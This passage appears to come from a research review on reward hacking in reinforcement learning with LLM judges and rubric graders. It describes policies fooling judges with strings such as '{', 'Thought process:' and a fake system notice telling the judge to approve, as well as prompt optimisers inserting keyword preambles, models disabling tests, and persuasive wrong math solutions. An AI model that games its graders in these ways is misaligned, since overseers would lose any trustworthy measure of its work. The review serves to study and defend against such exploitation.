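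*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares two judges, and its results are even harder to explain by looking at the judge alone. The researchers trained a policy on mathematics, using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. This worked well, so they fine-tuned the small model to judge more accurately. After about 450 steps of training against the fine-tuned judge, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted them. The policy never exploited the original judge, even though in separate tests that judge accepted empty symbols such as "{" 24 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the fine-tuned one. The researchers guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

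A system can adapt to its judge's quirks even when nobody updates a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt optimiser, a language model that repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The second model reviewed contract clauses, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of keywords the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model became no better at finding faulty clauses. Wahi's test sets of this kind had fewer than 20 cases each, so the percentages are rough. The optimiser also worked from accounts of failed cases, so it may have inferred what the judge rewarded instead of finding it by chance.

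### Multiplying two rates

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple account of why a policy exploits one flaw and leaves another alone. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Both rates are measurable before training, and their product gives the pattern's exposure:

exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

*N* is the number of answers the policy gives per training step, and *p* is the share of those answers that consist of the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, here the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. With *N* included, exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training.

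Each step in these experiments used 32 problems with eight answers to each, so *N* is 256. Suppose one pattern makes up 3 per cent of the policy's answers and the judge accepts it 61 per cent of the time. It earns 256 × 0.03 × 0.61 = 4.7 rewards a step. If a second pattern makes up 0.8 per cent of answers and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, it earns 256 × 0.008 × 0.90 = 1.8 rewards a step. Someone who had tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, although the first earns rewards about two and a half times as fast.

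### Seeding the policy

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of empty answer. Thirteen came from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, including "{", random characters, the single word "True" and a fake system notice with an instruction to approve the answer. The other, "Thought process:", came from Zhao and colleagues. They submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and measured how often seven open judges, which were given the reference answer, wrongly accepted it. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85 per cent of problems but almost never accepted the other patterns.

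The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Even a judge that accepted all of these patterns would have given an exposure below 0.03, far too low for the policy to learn to exploit them in a run of practical length. EleutherAI describes a similar obstacle in *Investigating reward hacking*, where it could not get high rates of exploitation in any run it was able to study.

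A few examples in earlier training data can change which flaw a policy finds first. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could solve or get past by tampering with the files. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to tamper from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time its rate of cheating peaked at over 80 per cent. It cheated by disabling the test, as some of the examples had done. A smaller model that learnt to cheat without any examples changed the puzzle's target number instead.

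Lyu and colleagues did something similar on purpose. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the empty patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They made three versions of the policy this way. Each pattern replaced 0.3 per cent of the answers in one version, 1.2 per cent in another and 4.0 per cent in the third, which kept its frequency independent of how readily the judges accepted it. They then sampled thousands of answers from each version to measure *p*, and recorded the exposures before starting GRPO.

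The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Twenty-four runs paired each of four judges with each of three versions of the policy, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more paired the other three judges with the same three versions on the hard problems only. The last three runs used a policy without any planted patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on a separate set of problems and used a hidden answer key to find wrong answers that the judge accepted. They dated the start of exploitation to when the share of these answers showing one pattern had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

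### What exposure predicted

Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of the pattern's false-positive rate and its frequency in the policy's outputs. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

Exposure also predicted the timing of exploitation. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, which would be expected if a policy starts exploiting a pattern after a roughly fixed number of rewards. The patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time they were exploited. The curve Lyu and colleagues fitted to these runs predicts that exploitation would begin at about step 57 for the pattern with 4.7 rewards a step, and at about step 150 for the one with 1.8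 if the policy didn't exploit another pattern first.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate when the task is to predict whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. If one picks an exploited and an unexploited pattern at random from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97 per cent of the time and the false-positive rate does so 94 per cent. The false-positive rate, which requires testing only the judge, does nearly as well because a judge that accepts no empty answers is safe from these patterns however often the policy produces them. No policy exploited xVerify. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance.

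That partly explains what happened with the improved judge. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges from *From Accuracy to Robustness*. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the exact string "{" on 63 per cent of problems and the original on 13 per cent, a much wider gap than in the earlier tests, which averaged over many kinds of empty symbol. Most of the original judge's patterns had too little exposure to become common within 300 steps. The experiment reproduces the puzzling result but doesn't prove that the earlier result arose in the same way, because these policies had planted patterns and the earlier one did not.

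The twelve-out-of-twelve result is also weaker than it sounds, because those runs began from only three versions of the policy, and planted patterns made up about a quarter of the data used to fine-tune each version. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. The table gives one of the two runs for each pair. The "claim of authority" is an assertion that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the "missing proof" is a statement that theorems prove the answer, without any application of them.

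| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Missing proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Missing proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
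| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. It did so within the range of steps the researchers had written down beforehand, but always before the midpoint of that range. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in the four runs with the first two pairs, and predictions based on frequency alone would have been wrong in the two runs with the last pair.

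### When another pattern takes over

The pattern that takes off first does not always last. In the table's second pair, "Thought process:" took off ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by the end of the run. A later pattern also replaced the first in two more of the six runs, taking off 20 and 130 steps after it. The patterns that took over had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

This happens because GRPO compares each answer with others in its group. At the start, the judge in these runs accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers, so a pattern accepted 69 per cent of the time was well above average. As that pattern spreads, the average rises towards 69 per cent and the pattern loses its advantage. Another pattern that the judge accepts 86 per cent of the time then has the advantage, provided that the policy still produces it occasionally. In one run, the policy had stopped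 producing the second pattern by then, so it kept using the first.

In these and the other experiments, every pattern that became common later in a run had a higher false-positive rate than the one before it. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but in a long run the false-positive rate may better predict which one it ends up exploiting.

Patching one flaw is not much of a defence either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy exploited something else in all four. Blocking the pattern that had originally come first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the new first pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30 per cent of the time.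 The judge accepted 26 per cent of the policy's answers anyway, so the notice gave little advantage and did not spread. Exposure counts the rewards a pattern earns but does not compare them with what other answers earn.

### Why it happened only on hard problems

The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern on the easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. The 24 runs with the first four judges form 12 pairs that differ only in the set of problems, and in 7 of those pairs the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems. Before fine-tuning, the policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times.

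GRPO's arithmetic explains most of this. The judge gives each of the eight answers in a group a reward of 1 or 0. Once centred and scaled within the group, that reward is called the answer's advantage, and it sets how strongly GRPO reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, the mean is *q* and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of

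(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

Suppose the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, and that answer is empty, as can easily happen on a hard problem. Then *q* is 1/8 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.5. On an easy problem, the judge might accept the same empty answer along with five correct ones, so *q* is 6/8 and the advantage is about 0.5. The judge makes the same mistake in both cases, but the update is nearly five times as strong when every honest attempt has failed. If the judge accepts all eight answers, the advantage is zero.

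Failed attempts at an exploit are also penalised more on easy problems. A rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.4 when the judge accepts one of the eight answers and −1.6 when it accepts six. In the first ten steps, the three judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23 per cent of all answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of those to easy ones. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61 per cent is therefore far above average on hard problems but no better than average on easy ones, where GRPO would not make it more common. Lyu and colleagues tried to account for this with a score based on the gap between the false-positive rate and the judge's overall acceptance rate. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mostly because it ranked the frequent patterns on easy problems low.

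The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets, so they differed in more than difficulty. The difference in advantages remained when the researchers looked at problems from one dataset alone, but they did not train separately on those problems. Dropping hard problems would be an unattractive remedy in any case, because the policy has the most to learn from them.

Larger experiments on programming problems, where the loopholes were in the tests rather than in an LLM judge, also suggest that difficulty matters. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 runs and measured how long it took for half of a policy's answers to exploit a loophole. Policies reached this point sooner when easy problems came first, a common practice, than with many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems are then concentrated late in training, where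 correct answers are too rare to compete with exploits. Sampling more answers per problem could also make policies reach it sooner, since rare exploits have more chances to appear. Using a simulator to choose a better order delayed the point by 97 per cent on average compared with four standard orders, without removing any problems or loopholes.

Deng and colleagues also found that policies that exploited a loophole more often before training did not always reach the halfway point sooner, and that repeated runs with identical settings varied a good deal. Exposure is probably more reliable for ranking patterns within one run than for predicting when the halfway point will come across different models and training set-ups.

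Models that are not being trained also cheat more on harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi at five levels of difficulty, and most used the loopholes more often as the difficulty rose. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the standard tasks, but they exploited harder versions with the same loopholes in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of attempts respectively. GRPO's arithmetic can't be the direct cause, because the models were not updated during the tests. They may have learnt in earlier training to look for shortcuts when honest work fails, but neither experiment tested that.

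### Learning from rewards without a theory of the judge

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy could have learned to exploit its judge without representing the judge or inferring what the judge would accept. The policy received mathematics problems and rewards. It sometimes produced an empty answer because of its fine-tuning, the judge sometimes accepted one, and GRPO made the accepted answers more likely. This is enough to turn a pattern that makes up 2 per cent of answers into one that dominates them.

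The order of events supports the reading that these policies had picked up a habit, in the sense used earlier. They began with whichever pattern was earning reward fastest, and switched to one the judge accepted more often only if they were still producing it. A policy that had worked out what its judge accepts could have gone straight to the most acceptable pattern, even if it had rarely tried it.

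The same mechanism could explain Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. If the policy already began answers with "Thought process:" more often than with "Solution", it would have settled on "Thought process:" even though the judge accepted both about equally often. This is a guess, because nobody measured those starting frequencies and the run used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

But a 1.5-billion-parameter model is a poor test of whether a policy can reason about its judge. A more capable model might notice a flaw after a few rewards, or try something it had never produced before, and its starting frequencies would then be a poor guide to which flaw it finds first. Lyu and colleagues also trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and had to plant the patterns because the policy rarely produced them. They did not test how well exposure works for flaws that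 arise naturally in a larger model.

If a developer already has a list of suspicious patterns, the check needs few extra samples. The 4,000 used to measure the frequencies amount to about 5 per cent of the answers in one training run. But the check works only for patterns that someone has thought to list and that a program can recognise. Su's layout would be harder to count than "{", because it comes in degrees and can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one. The plausible wrong solutions in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* would be even harder to count, because they have no fixed wording to search for.

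## A rubric grader checked against three other models

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues planted the quirk, so they knew what to look for. Developers who train on ordinary rubrics don't know this in advance, but they can have other models repeat the grading and see where the verdicts differ. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this throughout a set of training runs at the data company Scale AI, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

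### Two training graders and a panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on either medical or science questions. Each question came with its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI. The held-out graders were a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They received the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training graders.

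To choose the training graders, the researchers had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 2,000 questions and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science. In most of its disagreements, GPT-4o-mini passed an answer on a criterion that the panel said it failed. These errors, which a policy can exploit, made up 10 per cent of all GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in medicine and 20 per cent in science.

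The researchers also compared the models with human specialists, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject on answers by older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about as well as the panel members that checked it, which scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini was a few points worse, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel is useful as a second opinion, but it disagrees with specialists too often for its grades to be treated as correct.

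### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a policy's latest improvement was undeserved. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), they listed the criteria that the training grader passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject.

In this invented example, a user asks about heartburn, and the policy answers at steps 100 and 150 of training.

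| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 150 | Panel members accepting, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Fail | Pass | 0 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if symptoms persist | 3 | Fail | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why smoking makes heartburn worse | 2 | Fail | Pass | 1 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Pass | Pass | 0 of 3 |

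The newly passed criteria have a total weight of 10. The criterion about warning signs, with a weight of 5, is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 50 per cent. The smoking criterion doesn't count as an error because one panel member accepts it. The total excludes the plain language criterion because the training grader had already passed it at step 100.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Late in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answer.

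Part of the rise could be noise. An inconsistent grader will pass a few criteria for the first time at every checkpoint, whatever the policy does. While the policy is improving quickly, real gains outnumber these accidental passes. When improvement slows, accidental passes make up a larger share of the new passes, so the exploitation rate rises even if the policy has learnt nothing about its grader.

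GPT-4o-mini's score was highest at the last checkpoint in both subjects, while the panel's score peaked in the middle of training. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Noise doesn't explain this, because random changes in verdicts would not push one score up and the other down. The fall was fairly small, and the panel's final score was still well above its starting value, so training against the weak grader also taught the policy something useful.

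Results were similar on a test with different questions and a different grader. The researchers ran the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

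Larger policies also learned to exploit the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. They ran each size only once, so small differences between the sizes would mean little.

The decline was much steeper in *Rubric Dropout*, a later study from Scale AI (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out grader. On science questions, the scores Claude gave peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes almost all favoured Qwen.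 It failed at most 3.1 per cent of the criteria that Claude would have passed.

### Three ways of passing too much

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrongly passed criteria into three types of failure. In the first, partial satisfaction, the grader accepts an answer that meets only some parts of a criterion. For example, the rubric requires three items with an explanation of each, and the answer only lists them. In the second, the grader treats something implicit as explicit, giving credit for a statement that the answer seems to imply but never makes. In the third, imprecise matching, the grader accepts a related concept, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

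GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a limit of rubric checking rather than a weakness of one model. If so, a better grader would leave a policy fewer errors to exploit, but of the same kinds.

The similar mix is weak evidence for this because the method made it likely. To classify an error, GPT-5.4 read the verdicts and wrote one sentence on which structural requirement the training grader had failed to enforce, without mentioning medicine or science. A smaller model then assigned the sentence to a type. The procedure considered only criteria that a grader had passed and the panel had rejected, so almost any lenient grader would produce descriptions like these. Both graders also came from OpenAI, and they applied the same rubrics, which gave them the same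 opportunities to overlook a missing item or explanation.

It would be more informative to know whether different judges make mistakes on the same criteria in the same answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on research reports and records of coding work. The two main errors among frontier judges were accepting partial satisfaction of a criterion and adding requirements that the rubric did not contain. But the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which are closely related to the models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, overlapped by only 16 per cent on the reports and 21 per cent on the coding.

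This overlap is higher than chance, although Peng and colleagues call it surprisingly low. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges of about this accuracy would overlap by roughly 4 per cent on the reports and 7 per cent on the coding. By that measure, these judges shared three to four times as many errors as expected by chance, though they still made most of their errors alone. The best judge also matched the human annotators on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7 against their 94.5. This result is hard to reconcile with a general limit on rubric checking, at least for criteria clear enough to have a definite answer. The test included only such criteria.

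Other tests give evidence on both sides:

- **Different weak spots.** Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that GPT-4o judged criteria about the order of items correctly only 61 per cent of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller sibling of GPT-4o, was not in the test.
- **Shared mistakes.** Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities and writes no text. On quality ratings, the LLM judges repeated 96 per cent of Jev's most confident errors, against an expected 50 per cent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges never saw.

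Pan and colleagues found that judges were 7 to 12 points more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time instead of a whole rubric at once. Mahmoud and colleagues had their graders check the whole rubric at once. When they tried separate checks on medical answers, agreement with the specialists changed by less than 1.5 points, so checking the whole rubric at once probably explains little of what they found.

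The evidence supports a weaker version of the researchers' claim. Judges tend to fail in similar ways, but how often they fail depends heavily on the model, and many individual errors are made by only one judge. The researchers could test this directly by counting how often GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly pass the same criterion in the same answer, using only the verdicts they collected before training.

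Shared errors also limit what a panel of three can add. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, gives the same figure. For three judges with the same correlation, it gives 2.1. A panel of frontier models is probably worth less, because Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges were more strongly correlated.

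Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound, since one panel member's dissent is enough to keep a criterion from being counted as exploited. This holds for errors that only one panel member makes, but if all three were too strict in the same way, the exploitation rate would be too high.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Repeated checks by frontier models are expensive. Yang and colleagues put the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalisation gap, a measure that needs no other model. It compares how the policy writes when it can and cannot see the rubric.

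At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and let it write an answer, *y*. They then calculated how probable the policy found that same answer in two situations, once with the question and the rubric in its prompt, and once with the question alone. The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

gap = log *P*(*y* given question and rubric) − log *P*(*y* given question)

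Averaged over many answers, and ignoring any adjustment for length, this gap is the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. Gao and colleagues used the same measure. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it. If the policy starts learning tricks that only the training grader rewards, its answers without the rubric stop getting closer to those it would write with the rubric, and the gap stalls or widens.

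This works only if the answers written with the rubric in view stay good throughout training, and they did. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score any checkpoint in that run reached without it. Longer answers don't explain the narrowing either, because answers grew most in the runs with the weak grader, where the gap stalled and then widened.

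In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). In the comparison of policy sizes, the gap was narrowest at the panel's best checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies (steps 250 and 200). For the largest policy, it was narrowest at step 325, while the panel's score peaked at step 400. Stopping training at the narrowest gap would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training grader's highest score.

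These are good results for a measure that needs so little compute, but the exact matches are less impressive than they sound. In the medical run, the panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, with a dip to 0.369 between them, so chance largely determined which of the two counted as the best checkpoint. The measure also hasn't been tested on a collapse as steep as the one Yang and colleagues saw. And because it uses the policy's own attempt to satisfy the rubric as the target, it can't be used to check whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

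### The same judges without the rubric

Everything so far concerns grader error, where a grader passes a criterion that the answer does not meet. In rubric error, the grader applies every criterion correctly, but the criteria leave out something that matters, so an answer can gain points while getting worse.

To look for rubric error, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the three panel models but changed their instructions. They took the policy trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, which had produced few exploited criteria, and compared its final answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it.

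In the comparison without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

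The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent depended on the answer being free of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share it met of criteria about unwanted content slipped from 52 to 50 per cent. The policy began by meeting 26 per cent of the criteria that called for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, and ended by meeting 60 per cent. Its answers became nearly three times as long.

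However, the comparison without the rubric was not neutral about length. Conciseness was one of the five qualities, and the instructions told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims instead of measuring the share of claims that were false. As answers to the same question met more of the criteria that reward content, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The lower rating isn't an artefact, because a patient who reads a longer answer does see more false statements. But it mostly reflects the policy writing more, and much less a higher error rate per claim. No doctors compared the two sets of answers.

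On HealthBench questions, the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. Answer length may explain the small drop, since the trained policy's answers to these questions were only 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain this rating, because neither the policy in training nor these judges saw those rubrics.

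Even with these reservations, the result shows a disagreement that changing graders alone would have missed. The same three models reached opposite conclusions about the same answers when the criteria changed, so the disagreement came from the criteria. In the terms of the earlier subtraction, rubric error behaves like a shared flaw because every grader that follows the rubric repeats it, and a perfectly accurate grader would repeat it in full. A better grader reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. But even in science with the stronger grader, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with the model it started from.

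An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that rubric error and grader error can also make each other worse. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the training grader but, at every step, left a new random selection of about half of each rubric's criteria out of the reward. A template that satisfied one generic criterion was therefore no longer rewarded every time. Late in the science run, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected was 29.5 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent in ordinary training, and the average score Claude gave was 7 points higher.

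Better-written rubrics seem to help as well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, reports that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, or giving more weight to existing ones, but did not train a policy that way.

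## Wrong mathematical solutions that persuade judges

Mathematics problems, unlike most medical questions, usually have one right answer, so researchers can train a policy on a judge's verdicts and check its answers against a hidden key. Three 2026 studies did this, and in all three the policies learnt to write wrong solutions that their judges accepted.

### Judged accuracy and true accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts, using school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and updated the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. Most runs had two rounds.

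Zhou checked the results with a hidden-anchor audit, which compares the judge's pass rate with the policy's accuracy against a hidden answer key (the anchor). On 1,319 test questions, the pass rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent, so the policy would have looked nearly perfect to someone who saw only the verdicts.

The judge's verdicts caused this, not DPO. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

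Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and asking for a short structured answer. With reasoning on, the model solved 84 per cent of a related set of problems before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 8.6 points. This gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Zhou calls this bound "falsifiable", but no experiment could falsify it. Still, it shows that when a policy gives few wrong answers, its judge has few to accept, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

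### Does the judge score plausibility?

Zhou, like Wang, claims that a judge without a reference scores plausibility rather than correctness. This describes the judge better at the end of training than at the start. Before training, the judge accepted about 96 per cent of correct answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones, so its verdicts carried some information about correctness. After training, it still accepted 96 per cent of correct answers, but also 91 per cent of wrong ones.

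The best evidence that wrong solutions persuade the judge comes from changing how it grades. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 72 per cent of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted a pass only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent, even though the judge could still see the policy's solution.

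Zhou concludes that the policy's solution anchors the judge, which can solve these problems but doesn't when it is shown a finished solution. That seems broadly right, but when the judge solves the problem before grading, some of the improvement may come from doing more working rather than from the order of the steps. In a replication with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems first had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

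Having the judge solve the problem first also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the false gains, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The method needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that can be matched exactly. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse on programming problems when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

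### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

A developer who can't rebuild the judge this way might use a stronger one. Wang, who also trained policies on GSM8K, asked whether how quickly a policy exploits the judge depends on the judge's ability or on how much more capable it is than the policy. The two are hard to tell apart because replacing a judge with a better one also widens the gap between judge and policy.

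Wang separated them by crossing policies with judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 and 61 per cent of 200 held-out problems before reinforcement learning. Eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave 12 pairings. Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The gap between judge and policy was

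gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the policy's accuracy at the start. To follow the exploitation, Wang used a "fooled fraction", the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. A judge that starts by accepting 20 per cent of wrong answers and later accepts 60 per cent has a fooled fraction of 0.5.

Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead was the less able judge.

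| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Step when fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

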